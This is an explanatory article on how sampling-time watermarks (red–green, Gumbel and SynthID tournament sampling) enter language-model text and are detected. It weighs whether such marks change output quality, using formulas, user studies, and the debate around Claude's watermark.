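# Does Watermarking at Sampling Time Change What a Language Model Says?

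## How a watermark enters text as it is generated

A watermark in a language model's output is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Readers do not notice it, but anyone who holds a secret number, called the key, can test a text for it. Sampling-time watermarks add the pattern as software selects each next word, without changing the trained model or inserting hidden characters.

To trace machine-written text without a watermark, a provider can log everything its model produces and search the log later, or a developer can train a classifier to tell human prose from machine prose. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that a searchable log might reveal what other people had been using the model for. Classifiers make mistakes, and may make more of them on the writing of non-native speakers. Aaronson, then working at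 OpenAI, proposed a keyed watermark instead. A few months later, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published a different design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) described SynthID-Text, which Google had by then built into its Gemini chatbot. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, and several other major developers are adding marks of their own.

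People disagree about whether a watermark changes what a model writes. Much of the disagreement depends on what happens in a single random draw.

### Drawing the next token

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the network takes in the text so far and returns a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits ℓ into probabilities that add up to one:

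p(a) = exp(ℓ(a)) / Σ exp(ℓ(b)), with the sum running over every token b

These probabilities are the next-token distribution. Because the formula uses exponentials, adding a constant δ to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds by exp(δ).

The sampler, a piece of software separate from the network, then draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities and appends it to the text. The cycle repeats for the next token.

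Before drawing a token, the sampler may reshape the distribution, usually by dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature. Suppose one token has a probability of 75% and the only other token has 25%, odds of three to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to nine to one, so the probabilities become 90% and 10%. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, and at a temperature of zero the sampler always takes the most likely token. The sampler can also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens that together cover a chosen share of the probability.

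Entropy measures how open the draw is:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Two equally likely words give an entropy of 1 bit. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Aaronson gave an example with much lower entropy, in which the model is more than 99% confident that the word after "The ball rolls down the" is "hill". If "hill" has a probability of 99% and another word has the remaining 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. When a single token has all the probability, the entropy is zero and sampling can only pick that token.

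Anthropic gives the example of the sentence "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Suppose each word has a probability of exactly 50%. An ordinary sampler then chooses between them as if by tossing a fair coin. Each of the three main watermarking methods replaces or biases that coin toss in a different way.

### From the key to a score for every candidate

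*Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French developer Mistral in December 2026, explains the idea behind watermarking with coin tosses. Someone generates a series of heads and tails from a secret number with a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The series looks like fair tosses to everyone else, but the holder of the secret number can regenerate it. Twelve fair tosses would match it by chance only about once in 4,000 tries.

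A text watermark needs fresh numbers at every token, and a detector must be able to recover them later from the text alone. The sampler therefore computes a seed from the key and the last few tokens:

seed at step t = hash(key, the H tokens before t)

The sampler uses that seed to derive a pseudorandom score for every token in the vocabulary. Dathathri and colleagues set H to four in their experiments. If each word is one token, the sampler in the weather example uses the key and "today was cold and" to compute one score for "overcast" and another for "grey". It would compute the same scores in any document with the same key and the same four words, but changing the key or any of those words would produce unrelated scores.

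The width of this window is a compromise. With a window of one token, an outsider could work out parts of the scoring from a large amount of marked text. A wider window makes the scoring harder to work out but the watermark more fragile, because editing one word changes the seeds of all the tokens whose windows contain it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest two or three tokens for the simple version of their method. Aaronson's prototype scored each candidate token together with the four before it.

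Short windows also recur within a response. If the phrase "today was cold and" appears three times, the same scores bias the choice of the next word in the same way each time, and earlier work found that this can send a model into repetitive loops. Dathathri and colleagues avoid this with repeated context masking, in which the sampler records the windows it has already used for marking and makes an ordinary random draw when one of them recurs.

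### The red–green watermark

The method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which later papers call KGW, uses the simplest possible scores. At each step the seed splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, containing a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list containing the rest. The sampler adds a fixed bonus δ to the logit of every green token, applies the softmax again, and draws from the result. Writing P for the total probability that the model originally gave to green tokens, the new probabilities are:

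green token: p(a) · exp(δ) / (1 + (exp(δ) − 1) · P)

red token: p(a) / (1 + (exp(δ) − 1) · P)

Suppose the seed puts "overcast" on the green list and "grey" on the red one, and the bonus δ is 2. Since exp(2) is about 7.39, the odds of "overcast" rise from even to 7.39 to 1. Its probability rises from 50% to 88%, and the probability of "grey" falls to 12%. If both words land on the same list, both or neither get the bonus, so each stays at 50%.

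The same bonus changes the probabilities much less when the model is nearly certain. If "hill" is red with a probability of 99% and its rival is green with 1%, "hill" still has 93% after the bonus. Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose this soft rule after considering a hard one that bans red tokens. The ban makes detection very easy, but it can forbid "Obama" after "Barack".

### The Gumbel watermark

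Aaronson's method leaves the logits as they are and replaces the random numbers used in the draw. For each candidate token a, the seed yields a number u(a) between 0 and 1. The sampler converts it into what statisticians call Gumbel noise, −log(−log u(a)), adds the log-probability of the token, and takes the token with the highest total:

next token = the a with the largest value of log p(a) − log(−log u(a))

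*Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) states the rule in that form. On AXRP, Aaronson gave an equivalent rule that is easier to work by hand, which chooses the token with the largest value of u(a) raised to the power 1/p(a). When p(a) is small, the exponent is large and shrinks any number below 1 towards zero, so an unlikely token is chosen only if its u(a) is very close to 1.

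Suppose the seed gives "overcast" a u value of 0.87 and "grey" 0.62. If the model gives each word a probability of 50%, the exponent is 2 for both, the results are 0.76 and 0.38, and "overcast" wins. If the model instead gives "overcast" 10% and "grey" 90%, the same u values produce about 0.25 for "overcast" (0.87 to the tenth power) and about 0.59 for "grey", so "grey" wins. The u values look like fresh random numbers to anyone without the key, and over random u values each token wins with exactly the probability that the model gave it.

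Once the key and the preceding tokens are fixed, though, the next token is determined. With this key and context, the probability of "overcast" rises from 50% to 100%.

### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The seed gives every token a random bit, 0 or 1, for each round. In a three-round version, the sampler draws eight candidates from the next-token distribution, allowing repeats, so it might draw "overcast" five times and "grey" three times. It pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher first-round bit in each pair, breaking ties at random. It then compares the four winners in pairs by their second-round bits and the remaining two by their third-round bits. The final winner becomes the next token.

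A single round shows the size of the effect. Two draws from the 50/50 distribution give two copies of "overcast" a quarter of the time, two of "grey" a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. If "overcast" has bit 1 and "grey" has bit 0, "overcast" wins every mixed pair, and its probability rises from 50% to 75%. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the general formula for one round. If g(a) is the bit of token a, and r is the total probability of all tokens whose bit is 1, then:

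new p(a) = p(a) · (1 + g(a) − r)

The output of each round is the input of the next. If "overcast" gets the better bit again in round two, its probability rises from 75% to about 94%. If "grey" gets the better bit, the probability of "overcast" falls to about 56%. If both words get the same bit, the probabilities don't change. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds, which would take more than a billion candidates if the sampler drew them all, so an implementation can apply the formula to the whole distribution instead. After 30 rounds, one of the two words usually has nearly all of the probability. For a choice between two words, the effect is then close to that of the Gumbel watermark, although the method is different.

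### Finding the mark again

A detector needs only the key and the text, not the model or the prompt, because it can rebuild every seed from the tokens and look up the score that each token had at its position. High scores appear more often in marked text than in text written without the key, where they occur at the rate expected by chance.

For the red–green watermark the detector counts green tokens. In a text of T tokens, chance alone would make about γT of them green. The z-score expresses the surplus in standard deviations:

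z = (green tokens − γT) / √(T · γ · (1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-1.3B, a small open model, continue news-like passages with δ set to 2, and found an average of 159.5 green tokens, a z-score of about 8.4. They proposed declaring a text marked when z exceeds 4, which should happen with about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. At that threshold they detected 98.4% of the marked passages. They detected 76.7% with δ set to 1 and 99.6% with δ set to 5.

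Aaronson's detector for the Gumbel watermark adds up log(1/(1 − u)) over the tokens of the text. Each token contributes 1 on average if the text is unmarked, and 1.5 on average if the watermark determined the choice between two equally likely words. The basic score for SynthID-Text is the average of all the bits, over every token and every round, which is near 0.5 in unmarked text. Early rounds give stronger evidence because later rounds have less randomness left, so *TextSeal* (2026), which compares SynthID-Text with a newer watermark, scores SynthID-Text with an average that gives early rounds more weight.

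Every detector works better on longer text, because the surplus grows in proportion to the number of tokens while the noise grows only with its square root. If a weak red–green watermark makes 60% of tokens green instead of 50%, the z-score is 2 at 100 tokens, 4 at 400 and 6 at 900. Aaronson reported in the 2022 lecture that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal from the OpenAI prototype.

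Entropy matters just as much. A token that the model was going to write anyway carries no evidence, since it appears whatever its score. A list of the first 200 prime numbers and the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" therefore leave almost no room for a watermark. On AXRP, Aaronson described a theorem that the amount of text the Gumbel watermark needs to keep the chance of error below α grows like log(1/α) divided by the square of the average entropy per token. Halving the entropy quadruples the text the detector needs. Lattimore has since shown that a better statistical test needs less text, and that this test is close to the best possible for any detector that works without the model. No test helps when the entropy is zero, because a sampler that keeps the model's probabilities then has only one token to choose.

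Kirchenbauer and colleagues give examples that show how detection depends on entropy. A watermarked passage about the Bee Gees, where many continuations were possible, had a z-score of 12.73. A sports news item, which the model completed almost word for word as the journalist had written it, scored −1.13, and no detector could have distinguished it from the human text.

Anything that lowers entropy weakens the mark in the same way. Dathathri and colleagues list low temperatures, tight top-k and top-p settings, larger models (which tend to be more certain) and training on human feedback, which can narrow the range of a model's answers. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older Claude models may not carry the text watermark reliably when a user changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default.

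Most comparisons of watermarks report a detection rate at 1% false alarms. Researchers set the threshold so that one in a hundred unmarked texts would exceed it, then measure the share of marked texts that exceed it. For a 200-token red–green text with half the vocabulary green, the threshold is a z-score of about 2.3, or 117 green tokens. A detector with a 95% detection rate at this threshold flags 95 of every hundred marked texts and one of every hundred unmarked ones. The chance that a flagged text is marked also depends on how common marked texts are. Among 10,000 essays of which 100 are marked, the detector would flag 95 marked essays and 99 unmarked ones, so just under half of the flagged essays would be marked.

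The figure also means little without the text length, model and temperature. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) measures it on 200-token answers from the open model Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.7. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026) compares watermarks at the weakest settings that still reach a detection rate of 99%, which it says earlier work considered necessary for regulatory use. Mistral holds its own detector to a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

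### Distortionary and distribution-preserving methods

All three methods tilt the choice between "overcast" and "grey" once the key and the context are fixed. The literature sorts them by what happens on average over all possible keys. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, state the condition for a prompt x, a response y and a random key ξ:

average over ξ of P(y given x and ξ) = P(y given x) in the unmarked model

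A method that meets this condition for every prompt and response is called distribution-preserving, though many papers say "distortion-free" or "non-distortionary". A method is distortionary if its probabilities differ from the model's own even after averaging over keys.

An uneven choice between two words shows the difference. Suppose one word has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, with δ at 2 and half the vocabulary green. Half the time, both words are on the same list and the likelier one stays at 90%. A quarter of the time, only the likelier word is green and it rises to about 98.5%. In the remaining quarter, only the likelier word is red and it falls to about 55%. Its average over many keys is about 83%, so the red–green watermark is distortionary, because it shifts some probability from the likelier word to the other. The 50/50 example can't show this because the watermark raises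 each word's probability equally often, so the changes average out over many keys.

| Method | A 50% word whose score beats its rival's | A 90% word, averaged over keys |
|---|---|---|
| Red–green, δ = 2 | 88% | 83% |
| Gumbel | 100% | 90% |
| Tournament, one round, two per match | 75% | 90% |

Whether a watermark is distortionary depends more on its configuration than on the named scheme it belongs to. Tournament sampling preserves the model's distribution when exactly two candidates meet in each match. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a version with three or more candidates per match, which marks the text more strongly but is distortionary. Gloaguen and colleagues derive a distortionary version of the Gumbel watermark by weighting the model's log-probabilities less relative to the keyed noise.

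Dathathri and colleagues also distinguish how much text the guarantee covers. The weakest form covers one token at a time. A stronger form covers a whole response. SynthID-Text needs repeated context masking to achieve this, because a window that recurs within the response would otherwise produce the same bits again. The strongest form covers a series of responses taken together, which requires the sampler to also store the windows it used in earlier responses. For most of their experiments, they chose the single-response guarantee and accepted some loss of variety between responses.

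## The view that a well-designed watermark changes nothing that matters

Companies that watermark their models' text argue that readers lose nothing by it. When Anthropic announced Claude's watermark in August 2026, it wrote that the method has no practical impact on the quality or content of the output, because it changes only the source of the randomness used to choose words. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) had already claimed no effect on "quality, accuracy, creativity or speed".

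These promises rest on a proof about probabilities and a handful of experiments with people. The proof is solid for what it covers, but the experiments are weaker evidence than the announcements suggest, mostly because thumbs-up ratings are limited in what they can measure.

### Dice and the digits of pi

Anthropic explains the idea with a game of Monopoly. Suppose that instead of rolling dice, the players open a book of the digits of pi at a random place and use each digit in turn as the next roll, skipping 0, 7, 8 and 9, which aren't on a die. The change makes no difference to the players or to who wins. But someone with a record of all the moves and a copy of the digits could work out that the game had probably used pi.

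Ordinary sampling already resembles the game with pi. In *AI Text Watermarking Is Free And Good* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that samplers normally take their numbers from a pseudorandom generator, because true randomness is inconvenient to get. The watermark replaces that generator with one that the key holder can reconstruct.

In *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, Goedecke uses the words from Anthropic's weather example to argue that a watermark doesn't make a model choose worse words. If Claude prefers "overcast" to "grey" by 80% to 20%, users get "grey" 20% of the time with or without the watermark. Goedecke is responding to some critics who imagine that the unmarked model would have written the best word and the marked model writes a slightly worse one.

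Aaronson makes the same point about whole texts in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*. Nearly every output was already one sample from exponentially many possible texts, all about equally good, so a sampler has many to choose from. An answer of 200 tokens with an average entropy of one bit per token has roughly 2²⁰⁰ typical versions. The argument holds even if the versions aren't equally good. If 5% of a model's answers are bad, then 5% of its watermarked answers are bad too, on average over keys.

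The argument depends on the model's outputs already being random. Mowshowitz concedes that if they were deterministic, any watermark would make them at least marginally worse.

The Monopoly analogy is also imperfect because the players read the digits of pi in order and never go back, whereas in a watermarked text the same few words always produce the same roll. This can make repeated answers to one prompt less varied, but it doesn't affect the odds for a single answer.

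### Why the probabilities average out

The proof is short for one round of a SynthID-Text tournament with two candidates. The sampler draws both candidates independently from the model's distribution p. As before, g is a token's keyed bit and r is the total probability of tokens with bit 1, which is also the average of g weighted by p.

Suppose token x has bit 1. It beats any token with bit 0, and such a pairing comes up with probability 2 · p(x) · (1 − r), because x can be either of the two candidates. If both candidates have bit 1, a coin toss settles the match, and x comes out of such a match with probability p(x) · r. Together these give p(x) · (2 − r). If x has bit 0 instead, it can win only when both candidates have bit 0, again by a coin toss, and the probability is p(x) · (1 − r). Both cases fit the formula already given for one round:

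new p(x) = p(x) · (1 + g(x) − r)

Now average over random keys. Each token gets bit 1 under half of all keys, so g(x) averages 1/2. Since r is a weighted average of such bits, it averages 1/2 as well, and the two cancel:

average of new p(x) = p(x) · (1 + 1/2 − 1/2) = p(x)

In Goedecke's example, the watermark's effects cancel out across keys. For half of all keys, "overcast" and "grey" get the same bit, and the probability of "overcast" stays at 80%. For a quarter of keys, only "overcast" has bit 1, and its probability rises to 96%. For the remaining quarter, only "grey" has bit 1, and the probability of "overcast" falls to 64%. The average over all keys is 80%.

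*SynthID-Text* implementations can also use scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead of bits, as *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) does. With a random key, any two different tokens are still equally likely to have the higher score, so the winner is a fair pick between two ordinary draws.

Adding more rounds doesn't change the result as long as each round uses fresh bits. The first round preserves the model's own distribution on average, and the second round preserves, on average, whatever distribution the first one produced.

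With three candidates in a match, the cancellation fails. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) gives the exact probabilities for any number of candidates N:

bit 0: new p(x) = p(x) · (1 − r)^(N − 1)

bit 1: new p(x) = p(x) · (1 − (1 − r)^N) / r

If a word has a probability of 90% and its only rival has 10%, then with three candidates per match (N = 3), the likelier word's probability rises to 99.9% when it alone has bit 1 and falls to 72.9% when only the rival does. Averaged over all keys, it is 88.2%. The average drops below 90% because two copies of the likelier word often meet one copy of the rival, and both copies share a bit, so the second copy doesn't give the word another chance of a high score. A well-designed SynthID-Text watermark must therefore use two candidates per match.

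The result for one token extends to a whole response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and each factor depends on the seed at that step. If every step has a different window of preceding tokens, the seeds behave like independent random numbers, and the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages. Each average is the model's own probability for that token. Repeated context masking preserves this independence when a window recurs.

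The Gumbel watermark has a matching result. The token with the largest u(a) raised to the power 1/p(a) is also the token with the smallest value of

t(a) = −log u(a) / p(a)

When u(a) is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that t(a) exceeds a number s is exp(−s · p(a)). That is the formula for how long one waits for an event that happens at rate p(a), so the sampler in effect picks whichever token's event comes first. For a to come first at time s, its event must happen then and every other event must come later. The rates of the other tokens add up to 1 − p(a), so, with s running from zero to infinity:

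chance that a wins = ∫ p(a) · exp(−s · p(a)) · exp(−s · (1 − p(a))) ds = ∫ p(a) · exp(−s) ds = p(a)

In *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method*, Fu (2024) gives a proof for beginners and notes that the method is essentially the Gumbel-max trick, a known sampling technique.

### What follows from the proof

Anthropic promises that the watermark won't push Claude towards a word it would not otherwise have considered, such as "nubilous", an obscure synonym for "overcast". The formulas support this, since a token with zero probability stays at zero, and one with a one-in-a-million probability keeps it on average.

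Anthropic also writes that the mark "isn't applied" where only one answer is right, as after "2 + 2 =". In the published algorithm this follows from the token probabilities, with no separate rule for facts. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the collision probability from the SynthID-Text supplement, which is the chance that two independent draws give the same token. If one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%, two candidates are the same 98% of the time, and the key then has no effect. In the other 2% of cases the key determines which token wins, and it can be the wrong one. Over random keys, the wrong token appears exactly as often as it would have without the watermark.

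If a watermarking method preserves the probability of every response, it also preserves the average score on any test that grades one response at a time, because that average is a sum of scores weighted by those probabilities. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) describes this as an important practical advantage, because a developer with this guarantee does not have to re-evaluate the model on every benchmark and class of prompts.

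Christ, Gunn and Zamir introduced a stronger standard, cryptographic undetectability. Under it, no efficient observer without the key can tell marked outputs from ordinary ones, however many outputs the observer collects, so no benchmark can show degradation. The weaker distribution-preserving guarantee covers a single response averaged over keys, but a provider may use one key for millions of conversations. The average reveals little about measures that compare several responses with each other.

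### Twenty million Gemini responses

A live product can contain bugs that a proof about the algorithm doesn't cover, so Dathathri and colleagues tested the two-candidate version of SynthID-Text on Gemini's users. They routed a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Users could click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any response. Across about 20 million responses from both groups, they computed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates as shares of all feedback received.

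The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher than the unwatermarked model's, and its thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Both differences were well within the 95% confidence intervals, and the researchers concluded that people judged the two models' quality and usefulness to be negligibly different. Google then deployed the watermark. Anthropic cites this experiment in support of its own watermark, and Mowshowitz treats it as proof that watermarking has no downside.

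Random assignment and real users make this a better test than most in the field. The more ratings users gave, the smaller the effect it could rule out, but the article gives neither the number of ratings nor the width of the intervals. Most chatbot answers probably get no rating, although the abstract's phrase "feedback from nearly 20 million" responses could mean that users rated all of them. The table shows the margin of error under different assumptions, supposing that 70% of ratings are positive.

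| Share of responses that users rate | Ratings per group | 95% margin on the difference in thumbs-up rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000,000 | ±0.04 points |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | ±0.13 points |
| 1% | 100,000 | ±0.40 points |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | ±1.27 points |

Such small differences hint that there were many ratings. Chance alone would produce a gap of 0.02 points or less only about one time in 40 with 10,000 ratings per group, and about one time in 13 with 100,000. Neither result would be very surprising, though, and a small observed difference does not imply a narrow confidence interval.

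A large drop in general quality would have shown up under any of these assumptions. If the watermark had made Gemini repeat itself or write clumsy sentences in a noticeable share of answers, users would have seen it at once, and some would have clicked thumbs-down.

The experiment could miss errors that users don't notice. Suppose the watermark put a wrong date or a faulty step into one answer in a hundred, and every user who spotted the error switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down. If all users spotted the errors, the thumbs-up rate would fall by 0.7 points, which the experiment could detect with 100,000 ratings per group. If only one in twenty did, the rate would fall by 0.035 points, less than the margin in every row of the table. The real share may be close to one in twenty for some kinds of question, because people often ask a chatbot about things they can't check themselves.

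An effect confined to a few tasks would also be hard to detect in the overall thumbs-up rate. If 1% of the ratings concerned difficult mathematics and the rate for those fell by ten percentage points, the overall rate would fall by 0.1 points. Each user normally judges one answer at a time, so the ratings contain almost no information about whether answers to different people have become more alike.

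None of this is evidence that the watermark caused such errors. The proof gives a good reason to expect that it didn't reduce average accuracy. That conclusion depends on the proof because the ratings can't support it.

### Side-by-side ratings and benchmarks

Dathathri and colleagues ran a test that others could reproduce, using 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of English questions that need several sentences of explanation. The open model Gemma 7B-IT answered each question with and without the watermark. Raters compared the two answers for grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality.

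The researchers found no significant difference on any of the five. They analysed the ratings with and without ties, and published the answers and the ratings.

Asking raters directly about correctness is better than using a thumbs button, but a rater still has to know the answer or look it up to catch a plausible mistake. The sample is also too small to distinguish a 51–49 preference from an even split. Even with no ties, 3,000 comparisons would estimate the share preferring one version only to within about 1.8 percentage points.

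Dathathri and colleagues also found no significant difference in perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, or in scores on standard capability benchmarks. These results are expected from the proof, so they are mainly useful as a check on the software, where a faulty random number generator or a mistake in the masking could break the guarantee in practice. Using 30 tournament rounds raised the time per token on Gemma 7B-IT by only 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds.

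These results are all for the version of SynthID-Text with two candidates per match. The same researchers report some loss of quality with more candidates, so their evidence doesn't support the claim that SynthID-Text preserves quality in every configuration.

In *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, Goedecke tested readers informally with an online quiz. Each of the ten questions had three answers from the open model Qwen3-30B, one of them watermarked with SynthID-Text, and players had to pick the watermarked answer. Guessing gives an average score of 3.33 out of 10.

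At first, the marked answer was option A in six of the ten questions, so anyone who always clicked the first option scored 6. The first 278 players averaged 3.92, which looked like a sign that people could tell which answer was marked. After Goedecke reshuffled the answers, 73 new players averaged 3.4. The average later settled at 3.44 over about 4,700 responses.

With that many players, 3.44 is too far above 3.33 to be luck. Goedecke suspects that people who clicked A throughout raised the average, since the new order gave them a score of 4. That seems plausible, because if players chose A 44% of the time instead of a third, and otherwise guessed, they would average 3.44. The quiz is decent evidence that the mark isn't obvious to a casual reader, but it covers only ten marked answers and didn't test whether they were as accurate or as useful as unmarked ones.

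### What Anthropic tested and what it published

Anthropic reports that it saw no impact on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text in internal testing. On its help page about marking, the company writes that the watermark "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" of a response. It also expects a negligible effect on code.

The announcement includes no data from the internal tests. It doesn't give the number of responses, the tasks, how Anthropic measured creativity, or the size of difference the tests could have detected. It also doesn't compare the marked text with a seed control, which is a pair of unmarked runs that differ only in their random numbers. Two unmarked answers to the same prompt already differ, so without this control readers can't tell how large a difference "no impact" allows. Anthropic refers readers to two human studies by Dathathri and colleagues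 for evidence they can inspect, but those studies used Google's models.

The announcement also leaves out the settings. Anthropic calls its method "a version of" SynthID-Text that only changes the source of the randomness. That description fits two candidates per match but not three, and the announcement doesn't state the number. Nor does it state how many preceding tokens go into the seed, whether the sampler keeps a record of used windows from one response to the next, or how often the key changes, which matters for a guarantee that averages over keys. The help page says more detailed technical guidance will follow as it becomes available.

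Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. Anthropic applies the watermark to supported models worldwide, in its own products and through its cloud partners, and offers no way to turn it off. A researcher repeating the Gemini experiment on a current Claude model would have no unmarked version to compare it with.

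## The view that every detectable watermark has a cost

The weekend after Anthropic explained its watermark, the technology writer John Gruber attacked it on Daring Fireball in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*. Gruber accepts that a writing tool has to trade some quality for speed and lower cost, because those benefit the user. He thinks a hidden mark does nothing for the user, so he finds it unacceptable to sacrifice even "an iota" of clarity or meaning to add it.

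### Gruber and Jalkut on random words

Gruber's premise is that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. Google DeepMind illustrates SynthID-Text with the sentence "My favorite tropical fruits are mango and…", which a model is more likely to complete with "bananas" than with "airplanes". Gruber replies that the real choice is between "bananas" and "pineapple", and that a model should write "bananas" only if it suits the sentence better. Users don't give a chatbot a thumbs-down for choosing the less suitable fruit, so the Gemini ratings can't rule out this kind of loss.

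Gruber argues that a watermark must sometimes make a worse word more likely and the best word less likely. Unless the model's own scores are wrong, Gruber concludes, "by definition it must make text worse", and the only open question is how much worse.

Daniel Jalkut replied to Gruber in Bitsplitting's *AI Can't Adulterate its Own Writing* that there is no "one true token". He argues that a model offers several acceptable candidates and a reader may well prefer a less probable one, so a watermark that shifts the choice among them is as likely to improve the text as to harm it. He compares this to reversing the digits of every number a random number generator produces, which changes the numbers but leaves them just as random.

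Gruber (2026) replied the same day in *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text*. Samplers use randomness because it improves prose. The randomness in a watermark has another purpose, so Gruber expects it to make the text at least slightly worse. To the claim that only the source of the randomness changes, Gruber responds "I hope that's true" but thinks it highly unlikely, and asks how word choices could carry a detectable signal without affecting the meaning. Anthropic says code carries less of the watermark because it often has to be exact. Gruber thinks good prose is just as exact, and that sloppy prose works only because human readers can make sense of it.

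The argument about purpose is weak, because the keyed numbers replace random numbers that the sampler would have used anyway. Gruber's first essay also describes green and red word lists, which is not the method Anthropic names. The argument mostly holds for a red–green watermark, which lowers the more likely word's probability when averaged over keys. It doesn't hold for a two-candidate tournament, which leaves that average unchanged.

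Some of the criticism applies to sampling in general. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* compares two answers from Google's study, one with "respiratory failure" and the other with "cessation of breathing", and criticizes the fact that nobody can say why the model chose either phrase, though it acknowledges that this is also true of unmarked AI text. Gruber also objects that only the company holding the key can check for the mark, an objection that doesn't depend on quality.

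Gruber's question about the signal has a precise answer. A detectable watermark does change something, and the amount has a lower limit.

### What detection requires

Take one prompt and one key. Let P be the distribution of the unmarked model's responses and Q the distribution of its watermarked responses under that key. Let A be the set of all texts that the detector flags. Then:

detection rate = Q(A)

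false-alarm rate = P(A)

Statisticians often measure the difference between two distributions by their total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any set of texts:

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |Q(S) − P(S)| over all sets S

Since A is one of those sets, the distance can't be smaller than the gap for A:

TV(P, Q) ≥ Q(A) − P(A) = detection rate − false-alarm rate

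A detector that catches 99% of marked texts with 1% false alarms implies a distance of at least 0.98 between the distributions of marked and unmarked text, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they have no texts in common. This bound covers every watermarking method, because its derivation assumes nothing about how the watermark works. The false-alarm rate must be measured on the same model's unmarked answers, not on human writing. If the two rates are averages over many prompts or keys, the bound applies to the average distance.

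Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleMark*, prove a related result for watermarks that carry a message. If the distribution stays exactly the same for every key and message, the text contains no information about the message, so no decoder can recover any of it. They call distortion "the price of embedding". But they are concerned with secrecy, and by this they mean a difference that an adversary might notice, which need not reduce quality.

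The bound is lower for weak watermarks. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. At a 1% false alarm rate, a simple detector caught 39% of 200-token prose passages on both models and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. Subtracting the false alarm rate gives minimum distances of 0.38 and 0.55 to 0.58. The true distances could be much larger, since a better detector might catch more.

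A distance of 0.98 over a whole text can come from small shifts at each token, so it doesn't mean that 98% of the words change. Kim and colleagues show that if no token's distribution moves by more than ε, the distance over n tokens is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. A 200-token text could therefore in principle reach 0.98 with a shift of only about two percentage points per token. A practical detector needs a larger shift. If every token were an even choice between two words, and the sampler always favoured the keyed word by the same amount, that word's probability would have to rise from 50% to about 66% for the detector to catch 99% of watermarked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

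Existing methods can change the distribution of a single token much more than that. Kim and colleagues sampled the next token 10,000 times for each of ten prompts, with and without a watermark, and estimated the distance between the two distributions. They tested ArcMark and BiMark, two methods designed to preserve the distribution on average over keys. The distance was between 0.46 and 0.65, which means that with a fixed key, about half of the probability had moved to other tokens.

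### One key and all keys

The preservation proof in the previous section is compatible with the bound, because the proof concerns the average over all possible keys, while the bound concerns the key in use. Kim and colleagues give an example, adapted here to 100 answers. Suppose a model has 100 equally likely answers to a question, and each of 100 keys is matched to a different answer, which the model always gives under that key. Each answer still has a probability of 1% when averaged over the keys, but under any one key, a single answer has a probability of 100%. A detector that checks whether a text is its key's answer catches every marked text and 1% of unmarked ones. The distance is 0.99, the minimum that the bound allows.

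Now suppose that five of the 100 answers are wrong. With 95 of the keys the model is always right, and with the other five it is always wrong. The average error rate across keys is still 5%. The distance is 0.99 for every key, because it measures how much the distribution has changed, not whether the change is an improvement.

The same point holds for any quality score q between 0 and 1:

|average q under Q − average q under P| ≤ TV(P, Q)

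The distance limits how far the average score can move, but the score may not move at all. At a distance of 0.98, nearly any gain or loss is possible, including no change. The score doesn't fall systematically because the key is unrelated to quality. The hash gives "overcast" a high score in one context and a low one in another, regardless of which word is better.

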